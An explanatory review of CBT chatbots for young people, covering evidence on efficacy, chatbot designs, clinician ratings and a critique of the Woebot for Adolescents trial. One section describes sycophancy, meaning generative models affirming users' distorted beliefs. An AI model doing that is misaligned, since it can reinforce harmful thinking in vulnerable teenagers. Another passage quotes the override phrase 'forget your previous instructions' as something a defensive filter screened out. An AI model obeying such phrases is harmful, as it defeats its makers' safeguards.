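# CBT chatbots for young people: efficacy, risks and the limits of automated mental health support

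## CBT, chatbots and the measures used to judge them

A CBT chatbot is a computer program that guides its user through exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT) by exchanging messages. CBT is a structured talking treatment that works on the links between thoughts, feelings and actions. Most of these chatbots target depression and anxiety. The case for offering them to adolescents (aged about 12 to 17) starts with the fact that many adolescents have one or both conditions, and a large share of them get no treatment.

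Estimates of how many adolescents have mental health problems depend on what is counted. According to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Mental health of adolescents* (2025), one in seven people aged 10 to 19 has a mental disorder. Anxiety disorders affect 4.1% of those aged 10 to 14 and 5.3% of those aged 15 to 19, while depression affects 1.3% and 3.4%. American survey figures are much higher, probably in part because they rely on adolescents' own reports of their symptoms. SAMHSA (2026), the US government agency for mental health and substance use, found in its 2025 national survey that 15.1% of 12- to 17-year-olds, or 3.7 million, had a major depressive episode in the past year, and that 18.0% had moderate or severe anxiety symptoms in the past two weeks. A major depressive episode means at least two weeks of feeling depressed or losing interest in daily activities for most of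 the day nearly every day, along with problems such as poor sleep, low energy or thoughts of death. The rate of these episodes has fallen since 2021.

Of those 3.7 million adolescents, 57.7% received mental health treatment during the year, which leaves about 1.6 million who did not. The gap in treatment for depression itself is probably wider, because SAMHSA's *2025 Companion Infographic Report* (2026) defines treatment as counselling or medication for any problem with mental health, emotions or behaviour. A teenager who saw a counsellor about something other than depression therefore counts as treated. SAMHSA reworded its treatment questions in June 2024, and the new estimates are not comparable with those of earlier years, according to its *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases*.

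Elsewhere the treatment gap is mostly larger. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) pooled 40 studies in *Treatment Rates for Mental Disorders Among Children and Adolescents* and found that 36% of young people with a depressive disorder and 31% of those with an anxiety disorder had received treatment. Among adolescents alone, the rate for anxiety disorders was 20%. For any mental disorder, the rate was 43% in high-income countries and 6% in lower-middle-income ones. These figures are rough, because results vary widely between studies and the data date from 1984 to 2017. In national surveys cited in *The economic case for increased investment in the treatment of adolescents*, 11% of children and adolescents with mental disorders had received treatment in Kenya, 8.4% in Viet Nam and 2.6% in Indonesia.

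In *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*, Im and Woo (2025) attribute the shortfall in treatment to a lack of trained clinicians, high costs and stigma. A program that costs little and needs no appointment might avoid all three problems, but that would not show that it makes anyone better.

### How CBT works

A 15-year-old, for example, asks in a group chat about plans for Saturday and gets no answer for two hours (the situation). She thinks, "They don't want me there" (the thought). She feels ashamed and low (the feeling), so she mutes the chat and stays at home (the action). Staying at home protects her from a refusal, but it also keeps her from learning that her friends were at football practice with their phones in a locker. By Monday the thought seems truer to her, and she finds it harder to ask again.

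A CBT therapist would interrupt this loop at two points, the thought and the action. The therapist would ask her what evidence she has for the thought and what else could explain the silence. The therapist might also suggest that she write down what she expects to happen if she messages one friend directly, then send the message and compare the result with her prediction.

Several terms for CBT techniques recur throughout the research. Psychoeducation teaches the patient how thoughts, feelings and behaviour reinforce one another. In mood monitoring, the patient records feelings and what triggered them. Cognitive restructuring means writing down a distressing thought, weighing the evidence for it and looking for a fairer interpretation. Behavioural activation means scheduling activities that bring pleasure or a sense of achievement, because withdrawal tends to feed low mood. Relaxation training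 teaches ways to calm the body, such as slow breathing. Exposure means facing a feared situation, usually in small steps, until it becomes less frightening.

Im and Woo reviewed 14 studies of CBT chatbots, and their list of what the programs commonly offer includes nearly all of these techniques, but not exposure. Exposure, or facing one's fears, is a central part of CBT for anxiety, so a chatbot that leaves it out gives an anxious teenager a less complete treatment than a therapist would.

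### Purpose-built, general-purpose and companion chatbots

A teenager who talks to a chatbot about her troubles could be using any of several different kinds of product. A purpose-built chatbot, such as Woebot, is designed to provide mental health support and usually follows a planned set of exercises. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, handles any subject, and people also use it to talk about their worries. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, plays the role of a friend, partner or character.

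Results for one kind of chatbot do not carry over to another, because a trial tests particular content in a particular dose. Everyone who uses a purpose-built CBT program works through much the same material. Two people who confide in a general-purpose chatbot may have entirely different conversations, possibly without any CBT, and the company may replace the underlying model before the researchers publish. Companion chatbots also differ in aim, because they depend on users coming back, whereas CBT should leave patients able to manage alone. Likewise, a harmful conversation with a companion chatbot is only weak evidence against a program that can send only clinician-approved sentences.

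There is some direct evidence that the kind of chatbot matters. Im and Woo describe a trial with 148 Chinese college students in which the CBT chatbot XiaoE reduced depression more than a generic chatbot did. Among purpose-built chatbots, some follow a script, some select prewritten replies and some compose new ones.

Reviews sometimes group different kinds of chatbot together. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* (2025) puts Woebot, ChatGPT and Replika in different classes, though it notes that real products often fit more than one. The 15 trials it covers still include tests of all three.

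### Questionnaires and effect sizes

Most chatbot trials measure depression and anxiety by questionnaire. The PHQ-9 has nine questions about symptoms of depression over the past two weeks, and the GAD-7 has seven about symptoms of anxiety. The person rates each symptom from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day), and the ratings add up to a total. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its last question, on thoughts of death or self-harm. A trial that uses the PHQ-8 can therefore show that mood improved without recording suicidal thoughts.

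| Questionnaire | Range | Minimal | Mild | Moderate | Moderately severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 (depression) | 0–24 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–24 |
| PHQ-9 (depression) | 0–27 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | 15–19 | 20–27 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) | 0–21 | 0–4 | 5–9 | 10–14 | no such band | 15–21 |

A score in the moderate band is a reason to look further, not a diagnosis, for which a clinician would conduct an interview.

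Trials use different questionnaires, so researchers convert their results into a common unit, the effect size. This is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. For example, if the chatbot group averages 9 on the PHQ-9 after four weeks, the comparison group averages 11, and the standard deviation is 5, the effect size is (11 − 9) / 5 = 0.4. *Physical activity, mental health, and healthy development in adolescents* applies the statistician Jacob Cohen's conventions to trials with young people, counting 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

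The effect size also depends on how much participants' scores vary. If the standard deviation had been 4, the same two-point difference would have produced an effect size of 0.5. Papers label it d, g or SMD (g includes a correction for small samples), and some add a minus sign when a lower score is the better outcome, so −0.4 in one paper and 0.4 in another can mean the same benefit. Severity bands can also mislead, because the two groups in the example fall into different bands, mild and moderate, though only two points separate them.

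An effect size is also an average, so it does not show how many people recovered. Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021) raised this objection to research on psychotherapy for depression in children and adolescents. They argued that patients and clinicians need to know whether a patient is likely to improve by a meaningful amount or to get worse.

### Why the comparison group matters

Depressed adolescents often improve whatever treatment they get, partly because people tend to enter a trial when they feel at their worst. In *Comparing apples and oranges in youth depression treatments*, Stringaris, Burman and colleagues (2025) analysed 92 trials and found that young people who took a placebo pill improved by 1.9 standard deviations over the course of the trial, a very large change on Cohen's scale. A study that reports only that users felt better after a month with a chatbot is therefore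 very weak evidence that the chatbot helped them.

Trials therefore need a comparison group and random assignment. If teenagers choose whether to use the chatbot, those who choose it may be more motivated or less ill than the rest, and that alone could explain a better result. With random assignment, the groups differ at the outset only by chance, even in traits that nobody measured.

What the comparison group receives matters nearly as much. Its members may go on a waiting list and get the treatment later, or they may get only information, such as an e-book. An active control group gets another intervention, which may be usual care, a different therapy, or an "attention control" that offers similar contact without the components being tested. People on a waiting list know they have missed out, which leads to what Stringaris and colleagues call disappointment bias. Those who got the new treatment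 are pleased and expect to improve, while the others are let down, and both reactions can affect questionnaire answers. A waiting list also provides no company, routine or personal interest, so a treatment may outperform it for any of these reasons.

Cochrane, an organisation that specialises in pooling medical trials, reviewed CBT with human therapists in 2020. *Cognitive behavioural therapy for anxiety in children and young people* covers 87 studies of people under 19 with a diagnosed anxiety disorder. After treatment, 49.4% of those who had CBT no longer had their main anxiety diagnosis, against 17.8% of those on a waiting list or without treatment. This means one extra child recovered for every three who had CBT. The odds ratio, which divides the odds of recovery in one group by the odds in the other, was 5.45 for this comparison and 2.28 when CBT was compared with attention controls.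 Against usual care, the evidence was too weak to show a difference on this outcome.

Psychotherapy for depression follows the same pattern. *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression*, which repeats its pooled analysis with many different selections of trials, reports an average effect of 0.66 against waiting lists and 0.52 against usual care. Those figures are not specific to adolescents. For young people, Stringaris and colleagues found that comparison groups in psychotherapy trials improved by only 0.6 standard deviations, less than a third of the improvement on placebo pills. Part of that difference may be because the drug trials enrolled more severely depressed patients. Still, the therapy groups received more sessions and more hours of contact than the comparison groups, which Stringaris and colleagues describe as "easy-to-beat comparators".

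The label "active control" covers very different conditions. Usual care, for example, can mean weekly sessions with a counsellor or almost nothing. Zhou, Creswell and colleagues (2025) excluded active controls from *Moderators of cognitive and behaviour therapies*, their review of CBT for childhood anxiety, because they judged that these groups vary too much between trials to interpret.

### What CBT achieves without a chatbot

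Face-to-face CBT for anxiety leaves about half of young patients free of their main diagnosis. Pooled effect sizes for under-18s, against various kinds of comparison group, are a little over half a standard deviation for anxiety and a little under a third for depression. A chatbot that achieved an effect of 0.3 with depressed adolescents against a demanding comparison group would therefore be doing about as well as CBT usually does at that age. The same effect against a waiting list would be much less impressive. Face-to-face CBT is a poor benchmark for harm because few of the trials in the Cochrane review mentioned adverse effects. Those that did reported none, but it is unclear whether they looked for them systematically.

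CBT was offered through web courses and apps before it was offered through chatbots. These programs present the exercises as pages, videos and worksheets, and some include a human guide who checks in. Comparing a chatbot with one of these programs is fairer than comparing it with a therapist, because it shows whether conversation adds anything to the same material.

The evidence on these programs for adolescents is harder to reduce to one number. *Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both*, a review of online treatments that address depression and anxiety together, found two trials with children or adolescents. One gave 45 people aged 12 to 21 either five weeks of problem-solving therapy or a place on a waiting list, and found essentially no effect on depression (0.04) or anxiety (−0.11). In the other, 103 school pupils aged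 13 to 18 did a single online session on either growth, gratitude and values or study skills. The effect on depression was 0.50; the effect on anxiety was 0.32, which could have been chance. Neither program was a standard CBT course, and the first trial was too small to rule out a moderate benefit. For depression in general, *Exploring the efficacy of psychotherapies for depression* gives an average effect of 0.50 for guided self-help, in which the patient works through material with some human support. Bjornstad, Sonthalia and colleagues (2024) note at the start of their review, *A comparison of the effectiveness of cognitive behavioural interventions*, that existing research does not settle which way of delivering CBT to depressed adolescents works best. Non-chatbot digital programs can therefore reasonably be expected to have between no effect and a moderate one, and human guidance may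 be a reason for the difference.

### Who counts as young

All these benchmarks depend on age, and the chatbot literature uses age labels loosely. *Effectiveness of AI-Driven Conversational Agents in Improving Mental Health Among Young People* includes trials whose participants' average age is between 12 and 25. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* (2025) defines the "adolescents and young adults" in its full title as people aged 15 to 39. A trial qualifies if more than half of its participants are in that range, if their average age is, or if the trial's researchers simply describe them as adolescents and young adults.

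Each definition is reasonable for its purpose, but neither review's overall result describes people under 18. A study of 20-year-old undergraduates can enter both reviews, and a study of 35-year-old office workers can enter the second. A 14-year-old usually lives with her parents, needs their consent for treatment and may have no say over which school or household she returns to after the exercise. A 21-year-old university student has more control over these things. Readers therefore have to check the participants' ages trial by trial.

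## How a chatbot conducts a CBT exercise

A CBT exercise on a chatbot takes a few minutes and usually follows a fixed order. *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression* (Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile, 2017) reports that conversations with the first version of Woebot lasted between 90 seconds and 10 minutes. For cognitive restructuring, the order comes from the thought record, a CBT worksheet with columns for a situation, the thought it set off, the evidence for and against that thought, and a fairer version of it. The chatbot turns the columns into questions and asks them one at a time.

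### A session from start to finish

The session below is invented. Its user is the 15-year-old who asked her friends about Saturday and got no answer for two hours.

The chatbot starts with a mood check-in. A user might pick "sad" from a row of words and rate it 7 out of 10. The program can compare this rating with a later one, and can also use it to choose what comes next. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health* (2025) describes a version of Woebot in which users in a good mood went on to write about things they were grateful for, while users in a low mood got questions about what was wrong.

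Next, the chatbot identifies the problem to work on. She types, "asked about saturday and nobody answered," and the chatbot replies, "It sounds like this is about your friends. Did I get that right?" She taps yes. Every later step depends on this answer, so a wrong guess would spoil the rest of the exercise.

The chatbot asks, "When you saw there was no reply, what went through your mind?" She writes, "they dont want me there," and says she believes it 85%. The chatbot shows her a short list of common thinking errors, and she picks "mind reading", which means assuming you know what other people think.

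Then she tests the thought. The chatbot asks what supports it, and she writes, "nobody replied." It asks whether anything doesn't fit, and she remembers that Maya invited her last time and that there is football practice today. The chatbot asks for these facts instead of supplying them because CBT relies on patients working out the answer for themselves, a method called guided discovery.

For the alternative thought, she writes, "they havent answered yet, that doesnt mean they dont want me." Her belief in the original thought drops to 50%. "Everyone loves me" would have been a worse answer because she wouldn't believe it.

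The last steps are an action and a second mood rating. She decides to message Maya directly at six o'clock and writes down what she expects to happen. The chatbot sets a reminder to ask her about it tomorrow. She now rates her sadness at 5, but a two-point fall in five minutes proves little. The real test is Maya's reply. If Maya says the others would rather she didn't come, the thought was accurate, and continuing to look for thinking errors would be unkind. A therapist would switch to helping her cope with the rejection. A program can do so only if its makers planned for that answer or if it can interpret it.

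### The same message in three designs

That session went smoothly because the user cooperated. Im and Woo's sample dialogues go smoothly for the same reason. When the chatbot asks a user for evidence that his colleagues think he is incompetent, he admits at once that nobody said so. A real teenager might reply "idk they all hate me lol". How the chatbot handles that answer depends on how it generates its replies.

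A scripted chatbot follows a decision tree, a set of branching points with a prewritten message at each. If it offers only the buttons "Yes" and "Not really", the user can't answer in her own words. If it accepts typing, it looks for words it has rules for. It may find "hate" in her message and start a lesson on anger, or it may find nothing and repeat the question, even after she types "i said idk". The first Woebot was largely a decision tree, with software that interpreted typed answers at certain points. Fitzpatrick and colleagues found that ten of the university students who used it complained that it misunderstood them or couldn't handle unexpected answers, and four complained of conversations that looped.

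A retrieval-based chatbot tries to interpret whatever she types and then selects a stored reply. XiaoE does this partly by matching keywords, while Wysa estimates the user's mood and intention. Later versions of Woebot sorted typed messages into categories and sent the user to the matching conversation, according to its maker, Woebot Health (2024). Her message might be classed as loneliness. Woebot's 2017 reply to lonely users included the line "I guess we all feel a little lonely sometimes", which is kind but doesn't answer "they all hate me". A writer for Scientific American who tried Wysa and Woebot found that both responded in much the same way whatever the concern.

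A generative chatbot composes its reply word by word from the conversation so far. In two invented examples, it might write, "Ouch. That's a heavy thing to carry, even with a lol on the end. Who were you thinking of when you typed it?" or it could write, "Two hours of silence says a lot. You deserve friends who show up for you, so maybe take a step back from them." Both replies are fluent and sound caring, but the second is poor CBT because it treats the user's belief as a fact and recommends withdrawing from friends, which sustains the belief.

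| Design | Source of the reply | Typical failure | What makers can check before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | A fixed branch | Loops, ignored answers | Every sentence and every path |
| Retrieval-based | A stored reply chosen by software | A reply to the wrong problem | Every sentence, and the error rate on sample messages |
| Generative | New text from a language model | Fluent but clinically wrong advice | Instructions, training data and sample conversations |

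In late 2023, Woebot's makers randomly assigned 160 American adults, most of them middle-aged, to a rules-based version or to one that used a language model for the same exercises. Each version described the user's problem and asked whether the description was right. The language-model version was right 98% of the time and the rules-based version 69%, but the two groups reported equally strong bonds with the chatbot. Woebot's founder, writing for Woebot Health, suggested that checking with the user may itself come across as empathy, even when the description is wrong.

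### Controlling a generative model

Before the same trial began, testers checked the generative chatbot by playing 42 invented characters, each with a history, a mood and three negative thoughts, and found no breach of its rules. Afterwards the team read all 2,207 generated replies, with two people checking each one. None gave medical advice, made a diagnosis, used offensive language or answered an off-topic question. But when one user typed only that they felt "hungover", the chatbot replied that this can mean "having a good time and creating memories". This broke no rule, because the rules covered what the chatbot must never do, and a reply can follow them all and still be bad therapy. Reading every reply is feasible in a two-week trial with 81 people, but hardly so for a product with thousands of users.

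Makers therefore try to shape the replies in advance, most simply through a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions sent to the model along with the conversation. *A Prompt Engineering Framework for Large Language Model–Based Mental Health Chatbots* recommends that therapists help write the prompt, and that it set out the chatbot's role, tone and limits and turn techniques such as behavioural activation into precise directions. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning large language models for cognitive behavioral therapy*, used such instructions to keep a model to CBT strategies. Woebot's prompt instructed the model to apologise and repeat the request when it could not answer a question. Separate software screened each incoming message, so that phrases such as "forget your previous instructions" never reached the model, and checked each reply for banned words.

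Fine-tuning changes how the model itself responds. Developers take a model already trained on a huge body of text and train it further on a smaller set of therapy dialogues. The best-known product of this approach is Therabot, a generative chatbot from Dartmouth College. The Mental Elf, a website that summarises mental health research, reports that Therabot took over 100,000 hours of human work and that experts curated its training dialogues. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led its trial, gave Valley News (2026) a somewhat different account, saying that the team trained its own model from scratch on data written to match good practice. In both accounts the quality of the dialogues is crucial, since a model trained on weak therapy will reproduce it.

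Clinicians' role depends on whether a chatbot's replies are scripted or generated. According to CBS News, writers trained in CBT and other therapies drafted Woebot's conversations with clinical experts and revised them in weekly video sessions. The team could approve the exact words a user would see. With a generative chatbot, clinicians can approve the prompt and training dialogues and evaluate samples of its output, but they cannot approve each reply before a teenager sees it.

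### Hybrids of fixed steps and generated wording

Most makers try to combine the strengths of both approaches, though "hybrid" can mean two things. Im and Woo use it for systems that combine rules with software that interprets typed text, even if people wrote all the replies. Woebot for Adolescents is a hybrid in this sense. *A Relational Agent Intervention for Adolescents Seeking Mental Health Treatment* (Chiauzzi, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes a four-week program for 13- to 17-year-olds built around mood tracking and conversations tailored to what the user reports at that moment. The program encouraged at least 5 to 10 minutes of use a day and added elements of two other therapies to CBT.

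Some chatbots use fixed rules to determine the steps of a conversation and a language model to word the replies. *Generative AI in Youth Mental Health Apps* (Høgsdal, Kyrrestad and Kaiser, 2026) describes two examples. Alongside, which researchers have studied with pupils aged 10 to 18, combines rules with Anthropic's model Claude, which adds validating statements such as "I hear you Elsa. Not having friends can feel really tough." The researchers who studied it confirmed to Høgsdal and colleagues that the main chat function runs on Claude, so the model probably does more than add such statements. Moa, a chatbot inside a to-do app for South Korean students, targets procrastination. It uses predefined CBT rules to analyse what the student types, and then a small Korean language model writes the answer.

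Limbic Care, an app for adults, lets users talk freely, work through set CBT exercises or take a guided session that explores a problem and recommends an exercise for it. Its maker has added a set of clinical reasoning programs, the Limbic Layer, to an ordinary language model. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026) explains that the layer is most active during structured sessions and does little during open conversation.

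Fixed steps help prevent a chatbot from offering sympathy without ever reaching the exercise. They are less effective at preventing a bad sentence within a step. For example, if the model is instructed to ask for evidence and writes "What have they done to make you feel so unwanted?", it has followed the sequence, but its question assumes that other people did something to cause the feeling.

### What automates well and what does not

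Psychoeducation is the easiest part of CBT to automate because the lesson on how thoughts affect mood is much the same for everyone. Thought records are nearly as easy because they are already forms. A language model can also help users fill them in. Hodson and Williamson (2024) found in *Can Large Language Models Replace Therapists?* that models of the time could make reasonable suggestions for spotting and rewording unhelpful thoughts, but advised against letting the models lead treatment. Software may be better at reminders than a therapist seen once a week. The first Woebot messaged users every day or two, followed up on their goals and charted their moods weekly. Nine students said the accountability of daily check-ins was the best thing about it.

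Formulating a case is much harder. A formulation is the therapist's working account of how a patient's problems began and what keeps them going, and the therapist revises it over weeks. Dominic Candido, a psychologist with 35 years of experience who is not involved in Therabot, told Valley News that good therapy starts with a formulation, before any technique. He gave the example of a patient with panic disorder, social anxiety, recurrent depression and an avoidant personality. The first Woebot could not attempt a formulation, because its decision tree stayed the same for every user throughout the study. A generative chatbot that stores past conversations could try, but a single good session is no evidence that it can formulate a case.

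Candido also objects that an app responds only to the words someone types, while he watches how they behave and show emotion as well. A therapist sitting with the girl who typed "lol" after "they all hate me" would see whether she was smiling. The chatbot has to infer this or ask, and it probably has no way to detect that she took ten minutes to write the message.

Exposure lies somewhere in between. Heinz imagines a patient who leaves a therapy session with a feared task to carry out and takes a chatbot along for guidance. A program could list the steps and encourage a boy who dreads the school canteen to stay for ten minutes, but supervising him would be harder. Anxious people often get through feared situations with small protective habits, such as looking at a phone. Using the chatbot could therefore become part of the avoidance, which a therapist in the room would notice.

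People also handle most of the family's involvement. In the trial of Woebot for Adolescents, parents had phone check-ins every two weeks about medication, practical problems and safety, and each participant needed a relative who could help plan for a suicidal crisis. None of this went through the chatbot. If a teenager's low mood is related to arguments at home, an exercise she does alone leaves out her family's part in the problem.

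### Why agreeableness is a clinical fault

A CBT therapist accepts the patient's feeling but questions the belief behind it. The therapist might say "That sounds painful" and then ask "What makes you sure they meant it?" Generative models tend to affirm both the feeling and the belief, largely because of how companies train them. After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on people's judgements of which replies are better. People tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so this training unintentionally rewards agreement. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy, and Heinz told Valley News that it is present in these models from the start.

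Flattery does more damage in CBT than in an answer about holiday plans because it can defeat the exercise, which is meant to loosen beliefs the patient holds too firmly. The girl also presents her belief as a report of what happened, and the model has no other account of the group chat to check it against. Høgsdal and colleagues warn that overly validating replies may reinforce harmful ideas or behaviour. Chatbots also tend to give answers too quickly. Telling her that her friends are probably at practice would be agreeable and perhaps correct, but she would learn to ask the chatbot instead of questioning the thought herself.

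Instructing the model to challenge its users is only a partial remedy. A pupil whose classmates really are bullying her needs someone to believe her, and a chatbot that kept asking her for evidence would harm her. Scripted programs are prone to this error because they ask for evidence whatever the user has said. Telling a distorted belief from an accurate one takes judgement, and often information from outside the conversation.

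### How clinicians rate the CBT

A chatbot with "CBT" in its name may not deliver CBT. *Evaluating the Quality of Psychotherapy Conversational Agents* examined two such chatbots and found no CBT principles in their conversations. To assess the quality of CBT in more detail, researchers mostly use the Cognitive Therapy Scale. Raters score a session out of 66 for general skills such as warmth and for specific CBT techniques, and a score of 40 conventionally counts as competent.

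*Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5* (2025) gave mental health professionals and trainees two transcripts, one from the chatbot and one from a human therapist, and the 75 who finished rated the human higher. This is weak evidence about current products because the model was already old and the study used only one transcript of each kind.

Arthur Bran Herbener and colleagues at Aarhus University ran a study in which 65 students with mild to moderate distress each had a 30-minute session with a generative chatbot. A second model tracked the time and the conversation and moved the chatbot from one phase to the next. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot averaged 38.1 points for competence, compared with 40.3 for human therapists in 18 earlier studies, and reached the competence threshold in 30 of the 65 sessions. The quality of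 the sessions was therefore uneven. The chatbot did better than the human therapists on empathy and collaboration, and worse on finding key beliefs, guiding discovery and adapting to the individual. The overall gap was small (0.30 standard deviations), and there was no significant difference when the chatbot was compared with the six best-conducted human studies, according to *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. The raters were trained graduate students who knew they were scoring a machine.

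Rollwage and colleagues report much better results for the Limbic Layer. In their study, 227 people had live sessions with an ordinary language model, with the same model plus the layer, or with a licensed CBT therapist, and 22 clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. Models with the layer scored 43% higher than models without it, and also scored higher than the therapists. The comparison between models is more convincing than the one with therapists, because it held for four different models and only the layer had changed. Limbic's staff ran the study and the company sells the product, and a therapist working from typed text can't see the face or hear the voice, which Candido relies on. Emora Health, a provider of mental health care for children, points out that the study included no children or adolescents.

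Raters find fairly consistent weaknesses. In *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated replies to patients' messages without knowing whether a therapist or a model had written them. They judged the model-written replies to be about as good as the therapists', but sometimes generic and not challenging enough. *TherapyGym* (2026) found that all eight models it tested struggled to set an agenda and assign homework. That result is weaker evidence than a clinician's rating, because a language model did the scoring and the conversations had only five turns each, which left little room for homework.

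In *Designing an LLM-Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People with Depression* (2025), psychotherapists rated 48 dialogues between the chatbot and simulated young people. They gave 44 of the dialogues the top mark for safety and rated the chatbot's clarity 6.56 out of 7 on average. Nine therapists found the replies superficial, and some objected to the heavy use of words like "super" and "fantastic" and to language that was too therapeutic for the audience. Because the users were simulated, the ratings cannot show how the chatbot would handle a real teenager who gives minimal answers such as "idk".

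## Trials with adolescents under 18

Among randomised trials of CBT chatbots with published results, only two appear to have enrolled nobody over 17. Both tested Woebot for Adolescents, which its maker also calls W-GenZD, one with 141 participants and the other with 18. The evidence on whether these chatbots help people under 18 therefore comes mainly from the larger trial, which ran at a children's hospital in the south-eastern United States in 2022 and early 2023.

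### Woebot against group therapy

Chiauzzi and colleagues published the plan for this trial, and Gleason, Flom and colleagues (2025) reported the results. The patients were 13 to 17 years old, with an average age of 14.6, and more than three-quarters were female. All had come to the hospital's outpatient clinic with depression, anxiety or both. The researchers randomly assigned 71 of them to four weeks with the chatbot and 70 to four weekly sessions of group CBT by video.

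A licensed clinician led each hour-long group session, which had up to ten teenagers. After a short mindfulness exercise and a review of homework, the clinician taught one skill, such as questioning automatic thoughts or solving problems. The topics rotated, so a patient could join in any week. The hospital normally ran six sessions, but the researchers cut the course to four so that both treatments would last four weeks. The trial therefore compared the chatbot with a short course of group skills classes, not individual therapy.

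Before the researchers selected participants, the clinic's triage sent the more urgent cases straight to individual care, including patients with recent suicidal thoughts, psychosis, an active eating disorder or a history of mania. From the remainder, the researchers excluded anyone who had attempted suicide or had suicidal thoughts with a plan or intent in the past year. They also excluded patients with autism, an intellectual disability or a recent substance use disorder, those already in psychotherapy, and those taking benzodiazepines or certain sleeping pills. Of 558 patients screened, 141 entered the trial.

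The results therefore apply to teenagers whom clinicians had assessed and judged safe to wait for individual care. Offering an app to this group is sensible, but anyone can download a publicly available app without being assessed, and some of its users would be the kind of patients this trial excluded.

The researchers set no minimum depression score for entry. About a third of the patients started with a PHQ-8 score of 9 or lower, below the moderate range, so they had limited room to improve on the trial's main measure of symptoms.

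| Average score | Chatbot (71 patients) | Group CBT (70 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 (depression) at the start | 10.65 | 11.16 |
| PHQ-8 after four weeks | 8.75 | 9.42 |
| Fall in PHQ-8 | 1.90 | 1.74 |
| GAD-7 (anxiety) at the start | 10.68 | 11.27 |
| GAD-7 after four weeks | 9.11 | 9.74 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 1.57 | 1.53 |

Depression scores improved slightly in both groups, by almost the same amount. This comparison was a secondary aim of the trial, but it matters most for judging whether the chatbot works. The primary aim was to compare how practical and acceptable patients found the two treatments, and they rated them about equally. They also reported a similar working alliance with the chatbot and with the group leader.

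### The noninferiority calculation

Gleason and colleagues tested whether the chatbot was noninferior to group CBT, meaning worse by no more than a margin fixed in advance. They did not set out to show that it was better. A noninferiority test can be reasonable when the new treatment has other advantages. For example, a chatbot that was slightly less effective than a therapist might still be worth having if it were available the same evening.

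The margin was 2 points on the PHQ-8. For the chatbot to pass, its patients' scores at the end of the four weeks had to be less than 2 points worse than those of the group CBT patients, after allowing for chance.

The chatbot group ended with slightly less depression than the group CBT patients, a difference of 8.75 − 9.42 = −0.67 points. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −2.30 to 0.96. At the unfavourable end of this range, the chatbot would be 0.96 points worse than group CBT, which is within the 2-point limit, so it passed. The interval also includes zero, so the trial does not show that the chatbot was better.

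The paper's abstract gives the upper limit as 0.82. This kind of interval should be symmetric around the estimate, and −0.67 ± 1.63 gives limits of −2.30 and 0.96. The 0.82 is therefore probably an error, but the chatbot passes with either upper limit.

The researchers repeated the test in three other ways:

| Analysis | Patients | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main analysis, with missing scores estimated | 141 | −0.67 | −2.30 to 0.96 |
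| Adjusted for starting scores | 141 | −0.96 | −2.75 to 0.83 |
| Only patients with a complete final PHQ-8 | 101 | −1.49 | −3.54 to 0.56 |
| Only patients who followed the protocol | 82 | −1.38 | −3.61 to 0.86 |

The last row matters more in a noninferiority trial than in an ordinary one, because when patients skip their treatment, the two groups become more alike, and that makes a poor treatment look acceptable. The chatbot was also noninferior among patients who took part as intended, so skipped treatment doesn't explain the result.

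Adjusting for the chatbot group's slightly lower starting scores should have moved the difference between the groups towards zero, but it increased the difference. This would make sense if the analysis had used only the 101 patients with complete questionnaires.

Chiauzzi and colleagues had planned to compare the change in each group's scores, but Gleason and colleagues compared the final scores instead. Scores fell by 1.90 in the chatbot group and 1.74 in the other group, so the planned comparison would have given a difference of −0.16 instead of −0.67. The chatbot would probably still have passed, but by a smaller margin and with hardly any sign of an advantage.

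### No untreated group

The test supports the claim that the chatbot did about as well as four sessions of group CBT, but it cannot show that either treatment worked. In a noninferiority trial, evidence that the new treatment helps depends on the comparison treatment being effective. Without an untreated group, nobody can tell whether the group sessions helped these particular patients.

Scores fell by less than 2 points in both groups of the Woebot trial, an improvement so small that it could easily have happened without any treatment. Depressed teenagers often improve without effective treatment. In the youth psychotherapy trials that Stringaris and colleagues analysed, the comparison groups improved by 0.6 standard deviations, while both Woebot groups improved by only about 0.3 standard deviations of their starting scores. This comparison is rough, since trials differ in length and in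 how ill their patients are at the start.

Patients who started above 9 on the PHQ-8 improved more, by 3.8 points with the chatbot and 2.9 points in the group sessions. This larger improvement may not be due to treatment, because people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time even without treatment.

The 2-point noninferiority margin has the same weakness, because it is larger than the entire improvement in the group CBT arm. If a useless chatbot had left its patients at 11.16, where the CBT patients began, they would have finished 1.74 points worse than the CBT patients, which is within the margin. With only 141 patients, the confidence interval would have been too wide to show noninferiority, but in a large enough trial this chatbot would have counted as noninferior.

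A non-inferiority margin should be much smaller than the known benefit of the comparison treatment. The researchers took their two-point margin from trials of depression treatment in adults. Chiauzzi and colleagues cite one that compared behavioural activation with CBT, and Gleason and colleagues cite one that compared counselling with CBT. Two points may be reasonable in those trials, but it is too generous for a four-session course with adolescents, a third of whom had at most mild symptoms of depression.

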